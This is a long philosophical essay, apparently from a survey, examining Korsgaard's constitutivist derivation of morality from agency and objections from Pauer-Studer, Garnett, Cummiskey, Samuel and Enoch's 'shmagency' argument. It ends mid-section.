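Pauer-Studer also thinks that evil agents can be well unified. People who set out to do terrible things often reflect carefully on their plans, and they may well "operate as a whole", as Korsgaard says an agent must. Korsgaard could reply that careful planning shows only that these agents are effective, and that they might still lack autonomy. But she would then have to say what autonomy requires beyond choosing one's own principle, without simply adding that the principle must be moral.

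Her account also makes responsibility harder to explain. If bad actions are less fully the agent's own, the tyrant seems to be less fully the author of a massacre than an honourable man is of a small lapse. Yet we usually think that deliberate and well-organised cruelty makes a person more responsible. Holding the tyrant responsible for making himself a defective agent only raises the same question about his earlier bad choices.

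Even if tyrants are disunified, this may be the wrong objection to tyranny. In *Review of Self-Constitution*, Schlosser says that the unity of the tyrant's self seems to be the wrong type of reason for someone not to be a tyrant. We would expect the reason to involve the people he oppresses. Korsgaard can reply that oppression may be wrong because of what it does to its victims, while the requirements of agency explain why the tyrant can't dismiss this as no concern of his. This reply is reasonable, but unity then explains only why morality has authority. The content of morality has to come from the victims' claims, and Korsgaard still has to show that a unified agent must recognise those claims.

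### Whether a norm must be violable

Some philosophers would say that the problem arises even before we consider tyrants. They think a norm has to be something people can violate, since otherwise it only describes what they do. In *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004), Douglas Lavin examines the idea that being subject to a principle requires being able to go wrong.

Korsgaard herself has argued against Hume's followers that a rule can't guide someone who can't violate it. If a person's ends are whatever she goes after, she can never fail to pursue them, so a rule to pursue her ends couldn't guide her. But much the same seems true of the narrow categorical imperative, since nobody who acts at all violates it.

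If instead a norm need not be violable, the narrow categorical imperative could be a law for human agents in the way that Kant thought the moral law holds for a divine will. Such a will would necessarily act according to the law, so it would make no sense to tell it what it *ought* to do, but the law would still hold for it. Korsgaard could then keep her claim that every action conforms to the narrow categorical imperative. But the imperative could not be used to identify wrongdoing, since the swindler and the tyrant would conform to it like everyone else.

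Korsgaard's appeal to degrees is a way out of this dilemma, because agents who only partly conform to a constitutive requirement can go wrong and still be agents. But partial conformity makes sense only for a requirement richer than the narrow one, such as substantive unity or the moral law. Korsgaard then needs a separate argument that this richer requirement is constitutive of action.

### Constitutive and regulative rules

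Pauer-Studer thinks that Korsgaard's justification of morality conflicts with her explanation of bad action. Korsgaard justifies morality by arguing that an autonomous will is one that follows the categorical imperative, but she explains bad action by saying that an autonomous will can choose the wrong law, which implies that it could have some other law. Pauer-Studer concludes that we have to give up the claim that autonomy commits people to morality, and justify morality in some other way.

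Her own solution separates two kinds of rule. *Constitutive rules* define a practice, and *regulative rules* guide the people who take part in it. The same rule can be both. If a chess player moves a pawn sideways by mistake, she breaks a rule that guides her as a player, so her opponent corrects her and the game goes on. If she keeps doing it, he will eventually conclude that she has stopped playing chess with him, because someone who rejects the rules altogether is no longer a player.

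Pauer-Studer applies this to morality, which she regards as a social practice of making claims on each other. Its constitutive principle is Kant's formula of the realm of ends, which requires people to act on maxims that could belong to the common laws of a community of rational beings. Kant's more familiar tests guide people within the practice. Examples are whether everyone could act on a maxim and whether the person it affects could agree to it.

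She can then distinguish two kinds of bad action. The swindler may cheat his neighbour while accepting that people should not cheat each other. He has violated a regulative rule, but he is still part of the practice of morality. Kant similarly says that ordinary wrongdoers usually want the moral rule to hold in general but make an exception for themselves. The tyrant may reject the practice itself, in which case he risks losing his identity as a *moral* agent but is still an agent.

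This describes wrongdoing much better than the idea that every bad action makes someone less of an agent. It also lets Pauer-Studer say that moral principles keep their authority when people depart from them. She thinks Korsgaard's reply to Cohen's Mafioso example put that authority at risk by making it depend on how far the Mafioso happened to reflect.

The drawback is that morality no longer follows from agency. Pauer-Studer accepts this, and argues that philosophers can only offer reasons for a commitment to morality and should not try to show that it is inevitable. Her main reason is that other people's actions affect us, and without common principles we would be subject to their arbitrary wills. By joining the moral community, we gain a status that others have to respect.

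This gives most people a good reason to join. The tyrant is a harder case, since his guards already protect him from other people's wills. Pauer-Studer says the reason she gives goes beyond self-interest, because it concerns our dignity as well as our safety. But the tyrant may not care whether others respect him as an equal. If she replies that he ought to, she is relying on a value he can act without accepting.

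In a related doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Riverside, Bachman (2018) argues that the moral law is a constitutive principle of *shared* agency, so that morality is based on what it is to act together. This makes the connection with morality more plausible, because people who act together have to take some account of each other. But Thrasymachus's thieves also act together, and Bachman still has to show that they owe anything to the travellers they rob.

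Korsgaard's view of Kant has moved some way from the argument that Pauer-Studer criticises. In *How We Can Be Free*, she says that Kant came closer to the truth in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where he derives freedom from morality, than in the *Groundwork*, where he derives morality from freedom. She thinks a full account must combine elements of both. If people learn that they are free partly by recognising what morality requires of them, it is less surprising that they can recognise a requirement and still choose to violate it. But we can't expect someone who doubts that agency leads to morality to grant from the start that people recognise such requirements.

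## From universal principles to morality

Two people can act on the same universal principle and still try to kill each other. Garnett quotes an example in which Korsgaard concedes this. A woman and her rival want the same object, and she thinks she has a reason to shoot him to get it. If she treats like cases alike, she must accept that he has an equally good reason to shoot her. She can accept this calmly, conclude that they are at war, and try very hard to shoot first. Neither rival makes an exception for themselves, so both satisfy the categorical imperative in the narrow sense.

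To reach the moral law, Korsgaard therefore also has to show that an agent's laws must cover all rational beings and that the reasons in those laws must be public. A *public reason* has force for everyone concerned, while a *private reason* has force only for the person who has it. Korsgaard compares private reasons to toothbrushes, which are much alike, though each of us must have our own.

If the rivals' reasons were public, each would have to give some weight to the other's reason for wanting the object, rather than treat it merely as a warning of what the other was about to do. To settle who gets the object, they would have to look for a solution that both could act on.

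### A law for all rational beings

The argument against particularistic willing was about one person's choices on different occasions, so it does not yet commit a student who studies before her tests to any view about other students.

Korsgaard extends the law to everyone by returning to the one identity she thinks no agent can give up, that of a rational being who sets ends. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, explains that agents must therefore see themselves as members of a Kingdom of Ends. If the student makes laws for herself simply as a rational being, those laws apply to every rational being.

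The British philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that rational agents must see themselves as "abstract citizens" of a republic with such laws (quoted in Bagnoli 2025, *The Predicament of Temporality*). He pointed out that nobody is only a rational agent. The student who deliberates about tomorrow's test is a rational being, but she is also a particular person with her own worries and weekend plans. Korsgaard has to explain why the student should make laws as a rational being rather than as that particular person.

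Even if Korsgaard can explain this, the shooting rivals are still a problem for her. Each of them already applies the principle "shoot whoever stands between you and what you want" to all rational beings. Korsgaard's case for morality therefore depends mainly on the claim that reasons are public.

### The comparison with language

Korsgaard first argued for this claim in her 1992 lectures. In *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993), she attacked the closely related distinction between agent-relative values, which give reasons only to particular people, and agent-neutral values, which give reasons to everyone.

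The argument in the lectures follows Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against the possibility of a private language. Suppose you have a sensation that you cannot describe to anyone, even as a tickle or an itch, and you decide to call it "S". On Korsgaard's reading, to say that a word means something is to say that one ought to use it in a certain way. This requires someone to lay down the rule and someone to follow it, and the follower must be able to make mistakes. But the only test of whether a sensation is S is whether it makes you feel like saying "S", so you can never be wrong, and the word therefore has no meaning.

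Korsgaard thinks that reasons have the same structure. Calling the test a reason to study means that one should study because of it. Again, someone must lay down the law and someone must obey it, and the one who obeys must be able to fail to do so.

So far, the one who makes the law and the one bound by it could be the same person. Korsgaard says they are the thinking self and the acting self, so the student can lay down a law for herself and then break it. Korsgaard also allows that a person could invent a language for her own use. Wittgenstein's argument excludes only a language that its inventor could not, even in principle, teach to anyone else. If the parallel between language and reasons holds, a reason must be something one person could use to bind another.

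Korsgaard then tries to show that people bind each other all the time. If I call out your name, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse. In another example, a student asks to talk to her teacher. The teacher has a letter to finish and suggests three o'clock tomorrow, and the student agrees. Korsgaard thinks the natural description is that they have reasoned together and reached one shared decision. An egoist, in her sense, thinks that all reasons are private, whether or not he cares about other people. He has to say that the teacher and the student each consulted their own reasons and announced the results until their results happened to match.

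The egoist can reply that this only shows how easily people give in to each other. Korsgaard answers with an argument from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Suppose a man is tormenting a stranger, and she asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises that he would not only dislike it but resent it, which means he would think his tormentor had an obligation to stop. That obligation would come from his own objection. But he would have the standing to object simply because he is someone, and his victim is someone too, so he must accept that her objection obliges him to stop. Korsgaard thinks he can't escape by insisting that he is different, because in understanding her words he has already acknowledged that she is someone.

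### Understanding a reason and sharing it

People can understand a reason without sharing it. A chess player may see why her opponent wants to advance a pawn, and take this as a reason to block it. The shooting rivals also understand each other's reasons, which is why each is in a hurry. The comparison with language supports the claim that other people must be able to understand our reasons and perhaps take them up, but Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that they have to give our reasons some weight.

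In a footnote to the lectures, Korsgaard says that, strictly speaking, other people's needs and demands present us with incentives, just as our own inclinations do. This makes her examples more convincing, since a cry for help does seem to demand our attention before we have found any reason to attend to it. But on her account, whether we act on an incentive depends on our principle of choice. A man whose principle gives no weight to strangers' pain could hear his victim's cry, consider it and decide not to act on it, much as a dieter might with the smell of fresh bread.

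Nagel's argument also relies on how the tormentor would feel if the positions were reversed. Most of us would feel resentment, but the woman in the shooting example need not. She thinks her rival has a good reason to shoot her. She would hate to be shot and will do anything to prevent it, yet she does not believe he is obligated to put down his gun. Gibbard's consistent Caligula would respond the same way. Korsgaard may be right that hardly any human being could live like this, but the egoist has already granted that human beings are susceptible to each other's demands.

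Korsgaard's best reply to the egoist is that he has put the burden of proof in the wrong place. In ordinary life we seem to need a reason to ignore people, not to take account of them, and it is odd to suppose that people can think together but can't decide together what to do. This is a good answer to anyone who treats private reasons as the obvious starting point, but it doesn't show that an agent with only private reasons is impossible, which Korsgaard needs to show.

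Gert (2015), in *Wittgenstein, Korsgaard and the Publicity of Reasons*, argues that Wittgenstein's outlook counts against Korsgaard's wider project. Wittgenstein denied that people who follow a rule must be guided by anything like a mental representation of it, whereas Korsgaard thinks human action requires such guidance. He also played down the first-person point of view, emphasising the social functions even of concepts such as sensation and intention, which people seem to apply mainly to themselves. Korsgaard, by contrast, starts from an individual who looks inward and asks what to do.

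Korsgaard now emphasises, and Gert acknowledges, that she meant her argument only to be analogous to Wittgenstein's. She can therefore borrow the point that standards require the possibility of error without accepting the rest of his philosophy. She can also answer part of the first criticism, since an agent may have a principle of choice without having put it into words. The second criticism is harder to answer. The private language argument is persuasive partly because a lone individual seems to have no way of checking herself. If Korsgaard thinks the thinking self can check the acting self, a lone agent can have reasons, and the analogy no longer shows that the agent needs anyone else.

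### The nobleman who plots against himself

In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard argues for public reasons by considering how a single person stays unified over time. Her argument has the same form as the one against particularistic willing, but here a person whose reasons at each moment had force only at that moment would be a mere heap of private reasons.

To avoid this, an agent must treat the reasons of her past and future selves as having force for her now. A woman who sets her alarm on Friday for a run on Saturday is relying on her Saturday self to treat Friday's decision as a reason to get up. She may also go to bed early on Friday because her Saturday self will need the sleep. Korsgaard says that "shared normative force is the glue that holds an agent together", and she concludes that reasons can't be merely private.

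Her main example is a Russian nobleman whom Parfit imagined. As a young socialist, he plans to give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. But he expects to become more conservative with age and fears he will then want to keep the land. So he now signs a contract that will give the estates away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to.

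Korsgaard thinks this man is at war with himself. He expects his values to change, not to become irrational, yet he doesn't treat his later reasons as reasons. He treats them as facts to deal with, mostly obstacles, and tries to make sure that his younger self wins. His two selves are in the same position as the shooting rivals, and the younger one has shot first. Korsgaard concludes that he fails as an agent.

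It isn't obvious what the nobleman should have done instead. Garnett points out that Korsgaard cannot mean that his values should never have changed, although that would certainly have made him more unified, because a commitment to morality does not protect anyone against such changes. A thoroughly virtuous woman might have good evidence that she will later suffer a moral collapse. She might then have a duty to limit the damage, for example by giving someone else control of her money. She too would be plotting against her future self, but Korsgaard does not want to say that she fails as an agent.

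The two must differ in how they regard the change. The virtuous woman thinks her later self will be making a mistake, because some reasons apply to her at both times, whereas the nobleman thinks only that his later self will want something else. On Korsgaard's view, if he regarded his reasons as public, he would have a standard for judging how his later self behaves.

Garnett replies that a private reason can supply this standard equally well. He imagines a second nobleman, whose reading of socialist books has only strengthened his old-fashioned belief that nobles must look after their own serfs. This man thinks each nobleman has a reason to give his inheritance to his own serfs. The principle is universal, and it applies to him at sixty as much as at twenty-five, so if he expects to keep the land, he expects to act against a reason he will still have. He can therefore regard his future conduct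 as irrational, as Korsgaard requires. But his reason is private, since he needn't do anything for other people's serfs or care whether other nobles provide for theirs.

Garnett adds that even if only public reasons could unify a person in this way, Korsgaard would still have to show that agency requires such unity. A mere change of values also divides a person's life, and Korsgaard does not think that it makes anyone less of an agent. She needs to explain why failing to share reasons over time is different.

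### From my future self to you

The example of the second nobleman shows that reasons might be shared across time without being shared between people. The woman in the shooting example could save for her old age, keep last year's resolutions and give full weight to what she will need next week, while giving no weight to her rival's reasons. She would still be a unified agent if agents are unified by sharing reasons with themselves over time.

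Korsgaard's best answer draws on her 1989 essay, where she denied that a present self has reasons of its own before it cooperates with later ones. She can likewise deny that a person has private reasons before sharing reasons with others. On this view, people become persons by sharing reasons, so she needs no special argument to show how one person's reasons can become reasons for another. She can also treat the boundary between two people as the same kind of thing as the boundary between today and tomorrow. If reasons can cross one, it seems arbitrary to say that they can't cross the other.

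This reply shows that reasons *can* pass between people, but Korsgaard needs to show that they *must*. She argues that a present self must cooperate with later selves because they have one body and one life to lead, but strangers share neither. Two people carrying a piano upstairs have to treat each other's "wait" as a reason to stop, or they will drop it. But they only need to share reasons while they are carrying the piano, and Thrasymachus's thieves do the same during a robbery. The shooting rivals are not trying to do anything together.

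In a defence of Kant against Williams, Bagnoli makes the connection that Korsgaard needs. On her account, changes in our projects and relationships threaten our unity, and we can respond only by continuing to reason, since no one overcomes this threat permanently. Bagnoli suggests that the norm by which an individual organises herself also generates the collective called humanity. If so, a person could not use the norm to organise herself while ignoring its role in generating that collective. But the planner in the shooting example seems to do this, so a defender of Bagnoli's suggestion has to explain what is wrong with the planner's reasoning about her own life.

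Williams thought that people neither can nor should unify their lives to this extent. On his view, we assess what matters from our present point of view, and the desires that give our lives meaning arise and develop over time. So the young nobleman needs no excuse for acting on his socialism while he still believes in it. Anyone who accepts this will reject Korsgaard's second argument before the step that extends it to other people.

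### The charge of smuggling

Many critics suspect that derivations of this kind work only because the conclusion is hidden in the premises. Baiasu quotes the philosopher Eric Wiland, who compares people who claim to extract reasons from agency to people who claim "to pull rabbits out of hats".

One version of the charge is that Korsgaard starts with too rich a picture of human beings. Michael Smith objects that she derives reasons from the demands of our essential identity. Human beings are essentially biological, for example, and so might face a demand to reproduce that conflicts with their reasons to help other people and not interfere with them. Baiasu thinks this misreads her. Korsgaard starts from the identity of a reflective being who needs reasons. This identity makes no particular demands, and it allows a person to question every demand, including the demand to reproduce. A person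 acquires a moral identity only when she also *values* her capacity for reflection.

This defence answers the charge that Korsgaard starts with morality, but it creates a difficulty later in her argument. Baiasu says that someone who does not value her humanity can still reflect and is still an agent. If that is right, Korsgaard must explain how being an agent commits a person to valuing her humanity when she can act without valuing it.

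Baiasu also uses Kant's distinction between analytic and synthetic judgements to explain what a successful derivation would need. An analytic judgement, such as "all bodies are extended", only makes explicit what a concept already contains. A synthetic judgement, such as "all bodies are heavy", adds something new, so it needs a further element to connect the two concepts.

Korsgaard could define a reason as something with force for everyone. Morality might then follow easily, but the shooting rivals would say that they act on something else, which works like a reason in every way except that it is private. Alternatively, she could start with a concept of a reason that the rivals accept, but then she needs something more to connect it with other people. She offers language in her first argument and the unity of a life in her second. The rivals can accept what she says about both without putting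 down their guns, unless she adds the disputed claim that understanding a reason, or sharing one with oneself, already involves giving weight to other people's reasons. Baiasu, who concentrates on *The Sources of Normativity*, also concludes that Korsgaard's argument needs more work, and he thinks that completing it would commit her to metaphysical claims she might not want to make.

### How much morality would follow

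Suppose Korsgaard is right that all reasons are public, and the disputed object is a medicine. The woman owns it and needs it to save her life, while her rival wants it for five patients who will die without it. Each must give weight to the other's reasons, which rules out shooting simply because one wants the medicine for oneself. But this does not settle who should have it, since they might respect her ownership, toss a coin or save as many lives as they can.

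Consequentialists hold that the right action is the one with the best results overall, so they would probably give the medicine to the five. Some would even allow the rival to shoot her if there were no other way to get the medicine. Korsgaard rejects consequentialism. Cummiskey grants her whole derivation of morality for the sake of argument, but asks why a unified agent could not still be a consequentialist.

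Korsgaard first objects that consequentialism treats actions as a way of producing things. On her view, we judge an act together with its end, and any combination of the two that can't embody a good reason is wrong whatever it produces. Cummiskey accepts this, but observes that it only stops consequentialism from being the default view. We still have to find out which combinations embody good reasons.

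She also objects that the greatest overall satisfaction is a substantive end, whereas the principles of practical reason must be formal. Cummiskey replies that a formal procedure can lead to substantive ends. Kant thought that reason requires everyone to adopt the happiness of others as an end, and a consequentialist can add that we should promote this end as effectively as possible. Kant would say that stricter duties, such as the duty not to kill, limit what we may do for the happiness of others. But Cummiskey points out that Kant has to show this rather than assume it.

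Testing whether everyone could act on the principle of producing the best results does not exclude it either. On the interpretation Korsgaard favours, a maxim fails if everyone's acting on it would defeat the agent's own purpose, as happens with false promises. But if everyone tried to produce the best results, this would normally help to produce them. Public reasons seem to suit consequentialists especially well, since they think that one person's suffering gives everyone a reason to relieve it. Cummiskey notes that the American philosopher Peter Railton defended consequentialism in 1984 with a similar view of how personal reasons matter to other people.

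A Kantian might answer that moral principles must be ones that people can openly teach and defend, whereas the best results might follow if nobody believed in consequentialism. Cummiskey thinks Kantians face the same problem in principle. He imagines a demon who will destroy humanity unless everyone agrees to take a drug that makes them accept a different kind of moral principle. He says it is an open question whether the categorical imperative would permit or even require them to take it.

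Korsgaard also argues that utilitarians, who value truth only so far as it is useful, must tell themselves the truth about whether it is useful. She infers that truth comes before utility in people's dealings with themselves, and that utility therefore cannot be the principle that unifies them. Cummiskey replies that this is a fact about how people have to make decisions, and does not make honesty a basic part of what makes actions right. Kantians also need to know the truth about whether a maxim is universalisable, but they don't conclude that truth ranks above the categorical imperative. He adds that people may need to lose some of the truth to stay unified. Jill Price, who has an extraordinary memory for her own past, has written that most people make stories of their lives by forgetting an enormous amount, and that she has not been able to.

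If someone's only final end is collecting stamps, how far she can pursue it depends on which morality follows. If the moral law merely excludes certain maxims, she can go on collecting within limits. A consequentialist version would require her to promote everyone's good, and she might have to give up most of her collection to do so. Public reasons would rule out the efficient tyrant's ends on either view, so they would limit what an agent can aim at, but we cannot infer from them how far that limit extends.

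Cummiskey also argues that neither the hypothetical nor the categorical imperative determines how a person should combine her many permissible ends, such as stamps, friends and a career, into one coherent life. Korsgaard herself refers to a "missing principle" here. Without it, an agent could obey both imperatives and still be divided among her permissible ends.

Tenenbaum (2019), in *Formalism and constitutivism in Kantian practical philosophy*, raises the more general worry that constitutivists lack an adequate account of how the norms of agency relate to the ends people actually have, and so leave us alienated from the moral norms we are supposed to follow. Suppose a collector returns a borrowed album because her friend will miss it. If a philosopher tells her that she must return it to remain a unified agent, his reason seems unrelated to her concern for her friend.

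Tenenbaum proposes a reading of Kant that starts from the formal character of practical principles and derives claims about what constitutes agency from it. This may remove the suspicion that the collector returns the album for the sake of her own unity. But it also gives up the order of argument that made Korsgaard's project attractive, because it can no longer start from the mere fact that someone acts and lead her to principles whose existence she doubted.

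### Starting with other people

In 1992, Korsgaard noticed a problem like the one with the album. She said that even if we could argue from private reasons to morality by consistency alone, we would get the wrong result. I would have an obligation to *myself* to treat you well, which is a duty *about* you, but I would not owe you anything.

Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, turns this point against Korsgaard. He imagines promising himself to smile at strangers more often. If he is grouchy one morning and doesn't smile, he has broken a promise about the strangers, but he has not wronged them, because he did not make it to them. Someone who refuses to repay a debt, however, wrongs the lender. Samuel cites Tarasenko-Struc (2020), who argued that for Korsgaard other people can obligate us only because we grant them that authority. If so, a duty to repay the lender might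 turn out to be another promise to oneself.

Samuel thinks this problem results from solving another. Korsgaard locates the source of reasons inside the agent so that they can't be alien to her, but this makes other people more remote. *Alienation and the Metaphysics of Normativity* likewise argues that it is difficult for a theory to avoid both alienation from one's reasons and alienation from other people.

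Samuel's solution is to change the account of agency, following the German philosophers J. G. Fichte and G. W. F. Hegel. Korsgaard thinks a person first steps back from her own desires and can then share reasons with any other people she meets. Samuel reverses the order, arguing that she can step back from her own view only because someone she takes seriously has challenged it. Suppose she treats an object as holy, and another person whose judgement she respects handles it carelessly. Her view won't change if she regards him as a faulty instrument, but if she sees him as someone who judges things as she does, and who is judging her too, she has to ask whether she was right.

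This recognition has to be mutual in a strong sense. Samuel imagines seeing a friend across a park while she sees his reflection in a window, neither knowing that the other has noticed. They recognise each other, but they do not share anything. Two friends who watch a sunset together do share something, because each experiences it as watching with the other.

If Samuel is right, the shooting rivals could not have become agents alone, with only private reasons. This is harder for Korsgaard's opponents to answer than the comparison with language. But the rivals may have learned to reflect from parents, teachers and friends, and a further argument is needed to show that they must now recognise each other. People have often recognised the members of their own community as equals while denying that outsiders counted.

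The philosopher Stephen Darwall tries to derive morality from mutual recognition, arguing that people who hold each other accountable are committed to the equal dignity of free and rational persons. Samuel does not claim to derive morality this way. He is sympathetic to Darwall's attempt, but suspects that it will run into Hegel's complaint that Kant's principle is empty. He compares agency to the capacity for language, which people can exercise only by speaking a particular language, such as English or Mandarin, though the capacity itself doesn't determine which one. Similarly, people recognise each other only as friends, colleagues, citizens and so on, and these roles determine what they owe each other. For example, someone who wanders into a courtroom and describes what he saw is not a witness until the court recognises him as one. Once it does, he may testify to what he saw but not repeat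 hearsay.

On this view, even being a person is such a role, the most general one that modern societies have developed. Samuel thinks there could be a coherent society, like the one the *Analects* of Confucius proposes, in which every duty belonged to a particular relationship, such as parent and child or subject and sovereign. Its members would be agents but would owe each other nothing simply as persons. The limits on an agent's ends would then depend on the society that formed her. Samuel admits that this offers little to people whose own society oppresses them, because they can't appeal to a standpoint outside all societies to criticise it. He regards their alienation as a real problem in life, and fears that more philosophy about the foundations of morality will not solve it.

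## Why be an agent? The dispute over authority since 2006

Even if Korsgaard's derivation succeeds, and anyone who acts is committed to the moral law, someone could still ask why she should care about being an agent. David Enoch (2006) argues in *Agency, shmagency* that constitutivists cannot answer this question, and that this failure defeats every version of their view.

### The chess player who doesn't care about checkmate

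Enoch compares agency with games. Chess has a constitutive aim, since someone who doesn't try to checkmate her opponent isn't really playing. This aim makes some moves correct and others mistakes, but it doesn't settle what a player ought to do, even in the middle of a game. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, imagines a player whose building is about to collapse. Advancing her rook may still be the correct chess move, but she should get out. The rules of chess bear on what she should do only if she has a reason to play, and the rules can't supply that reason.

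Suppose a man moves chess pieces around without caring about checkmate. If we tell him that he isn't playing chess, he can agree and carry on. Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, who is very much like an agent but lacks whatever aim defines agency. Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) quotes a speech in which the shmagent tells Korsgaard, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." He grants that he may not count as an agent unless he aims at constituting himself, but he asks why he should be an agent when he is happy to perform "shmactions" instead.

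For the sake of argument, Enoch accepts his opponents' accounts of what agency is, and accepts that norms follow from them. He objects that these norms give us a reason to do as they require only if we have a reason to be agents. He doesn't deny that we may have such a reason. But it would have to come from somewhere other than the nature of agency, and then the nature of agency would not be the ultimate source of what we ought to do.

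The objection applies to Korsgaard's comparison with houses. A leaking roof should trouble a builder only if he had some reason to build a house rather than, say, a pergola.

Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, restates the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. If constitutivism is true, we can't escape the features of agency that explain our reasons.
2. We can escape them.
3. Therefore constitutivism is false.

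Most of Enoch's critics deny the second premise.

### Whether anyone can stand outside agency

Korsgaard's remark that choosing not to act is itself an action suggests a reply to Enoch, which Ferrero develops. He describes agency as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to what one sees as reasons, and to ask other people for their reasons and give them one's own. He expects all constitutivists to accept this description. He thinks agency differs from chess in two ways.

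Agency has the widest jurisdiction of any activity. Someone who plays chess, signs a contract or joins a church is also exercising agency, and so is someone who gives up any of these things. Agency is also closed under reflection. A chess player can stop playing while she considers whether to return to the game, but nobody can stop exercising agency while she considers whether to be an agent, because considering reasons is itself an exercise of agency.

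If this is right, the shmagent's challenge is self-defeating. Anyone who sincerely asks for a reason to be an agent, and would respond to a good answer, is already an agent. A being indifferent to reasons might happen to make the same sounds, but Ferrero thinks this would matter no more than a parrot reciting them.

Enoch anticipated something like this reply. He suggested that a person might admit she can't leave the game of agency but play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aims as her own. Ferrero asks in reply what half-hearted playing amounts to. Suppose someone forces a woman at gunpoint to play chess. She may make legal moves without trying to win, but she is still acting for a purpose of her own, which is to stay alive. She can pretend to play chess, but she can't pretend to be an agent without being one, because pretending is itself a way of acting. Some people find agency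 a burden, and give in to temptation or put off hard decisions. Ferrero takes this to show only that meeting the standards of agency can be difficult.

"Inescapable" may be the wrong word for agency. Silverstein points out that people escape it every night by falling asleep, and that they can escape it for good by dying. Having to act in order to leave agency on purpose doesn't trap a person in it, just as a man isn't trapped in his office because he must do something there, such as stand up, in order to leave. He can also sensibly ask whether to stay.

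Ferrero allows that people can stop being agents, even deliberately. But he argues that a woman who is considering suicide is weighing reasons, and that if she decides on it she has to take the means. She is therefore applying the standards of agency to her own future, not ignoring them. Silverstein's examples don't refute this argument, but it shows only that anyone who asks for reasons does so as an agent, not that she will find any.

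### From inescapability to authority

In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch (2011) replied that inescapability could not give agency authority anyway. He argued that constitutive norms might be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have. In a passage that Leffler quotes, he wrote that inferring "you should" from "you inescapably do" is no better than inferring it from "you actually do".

His example is a reluctant patriot who thinks patriotism is morally unjustified, but who is moved by the national anthem and cares how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup. He has tried to stop caring and failed. Telling him that he does care doesn't answer his question of whether he should. If we likewise can't help aiming to unify ourselves, we can still ask whether we should.

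The example counts against anyone who bases authority on the mere fact that we can't escape an aim. Leffler defends Ferrero by pointing out that Ferrero uses inescapability only to show that nobody can ask for reasons from outside agency, which leaves constitutivists free to explain the authority of agency's norms in some further way. This defence is fair, but it means that the argument from inescapability gives Korsgaard less than she needs. She wants to show that the moral law binds us, and Ferrero has shown at most that we can't demand a reason to be agents from outside agency.

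*Shmagency Revisited* also criticises Enoch's opponents for treating the sceptic as someone they must beat in a debate. Suppose a philosopher argues in a paper that writing philosophy papers corrupts the mind. She is inconsistent, but if her argument is sound, other philosophers still ought to stop writing papers. Enoch thinks the shmagent likewise only dramatises a difficulty that we face because of our own commitments, so showing that he contradicts himself does not remove it.

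This is a good answer to the claim that the sceptic's inconsistency vindicates agency. But the philosopher in the example has an argument that writing papers is bad, whereas Enoch has no corresponding argument that we lack a reason to be agents. He asks why agency's standards have authority, and infers from the example of chess that the nature of agency can't explain this.

Ferrero accepts that an agent can ask whether she has a reason to be one. He denies that her inquiry is circular, even though she has to rely on the standards of agency to conduct it. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal whether or not anyone has a reason to play. Likewise, the standards of practical reasoning determine what counts as a good answer to a practical question, even if the answer is that she should not be an agent.

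That answer would require her to stop responding to reasons at once, but stopping *because* of it would be one more response to a reason. An ordinary suicide involves no such paradox, since the person's reasons continue to apply until she has carried out her decision. Ferrero thinks the paradox casts doubt on whether it makes sense to demand that agents justify their agency.

Ferrero also admits that his reply disarms one kind of sceptic without refuting him. He discusses Barry Stroud's 1968 objection that arguments against scepticism about the external world can show how we have to think, but not that the world is that way. Ferrero isn't sure that this limitation carries over to norms, and he doubts that it should trouble us much. If no rational being could be persuaded that practical norms lack authority, that already seems to him a strong result. But Korsgaard's critics need not be sceptics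 about all norms. A philosopher who thinks that cruelty is wrong because of what it does to the victim can reject her explanation of why it is wrong and still accept the norm against it.

### Who can ask for reasons

Silverstein hopes to answer Enoch without relying on inescapability. He distinguishes two ways of asking why one should be an agent. An agent may ask whether to remain one, or a non-agent may ask whether to become one.

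Agents ask the first question all the time, for example when they decide whether to take a nap, have a general or a local anaesthetic, or throw themselves on a grenade to save their comrades. Silverstein thinks that the norms of agency will sometimes favour ceasing to be an agent, and that this does not undermine those norms. Suppose that all action aims at pleasure. People often enjoy themselves more when they stop pursuing pleasure, so a norm of seeking pleasure could give them reason to stop deliberating for a while. They would still be following the norm in deciding to stop. The norm has authority over someone because she is an agent now, whether or not she has a reason to remain one.

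Silverstein thinks the second question makes no sense. Nobody wakes up for a reason, because a sleeping person cannot yet act for one. Enoch might reply that a shmagent could instead have reasons for shmaction. But inventing a word does not show that it describes anything. We could say that rocks perform "ractions" without discovering any new questions about what rocks ought to do. Nor can Enoch just reply that shmagents are very similar to agents. He has agreed to assume that the constitutivist is right about what makes something an agent, and a being without those features might be no more like an agent than a game without a board and pieces would be like chess.

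David Velleman, who thinks that action aims at self-understanding, gives a related reply. As Leffler presents it, asking from outside agency whether to be an agent is like asking "Is a tree taller?" without saying taller than what, because the question lacks a standard for a correct answer. Enoch responds that the question seems to make perfect sense, and most people who hear it probably agree. However, they may be hearing it as a question about what they, who are already agents, should do.

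Silverstein supports his reply with a view about what reasons are. He thinks reasons exist only for beings that can act on them. Squirrels, for example, have no reasons for what they do, because they can't reason their way to it. He concludes that agency needs no further norm to give it authority. In his view, a reason for action just is a consideration that bears in the right way on agency's constitutive aim.

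The conclusion goes further than the remarks about squirrels. A realist about reasons, such as Scanlon or Parfit, can agree that only agents have reasons but deny that the nature of agency determines which reasons they have. Similarly, only creatures that can hear can enjoy music, but we don't learn which music is good by studying hearing. Hille Paakkunainen made a similar objection in 2018. An agent who asks a question need not answer it only by the standards of agency. A chess player who will lose her home unless she loses the game has an excellent reason to play badly that doesn't come from the standards of chess.

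Silverstein calls his explanation the constitutivist's story and allows that it may have gaps. He has shown that *if* reasons are what constitutivists think they are, the shmagent raises no additional problem. Korsgaard can use this result because she already traces reasons to the principles of rational choice. But it does not help someone still deciding whether she is right about that.

### Doing without a reason to be an agent

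Paakkunainen thinks both sides have worried about the wrong thing. Constitutivism may be true even if a shmagent can ask for a reason to be an agent and there is no such reason.
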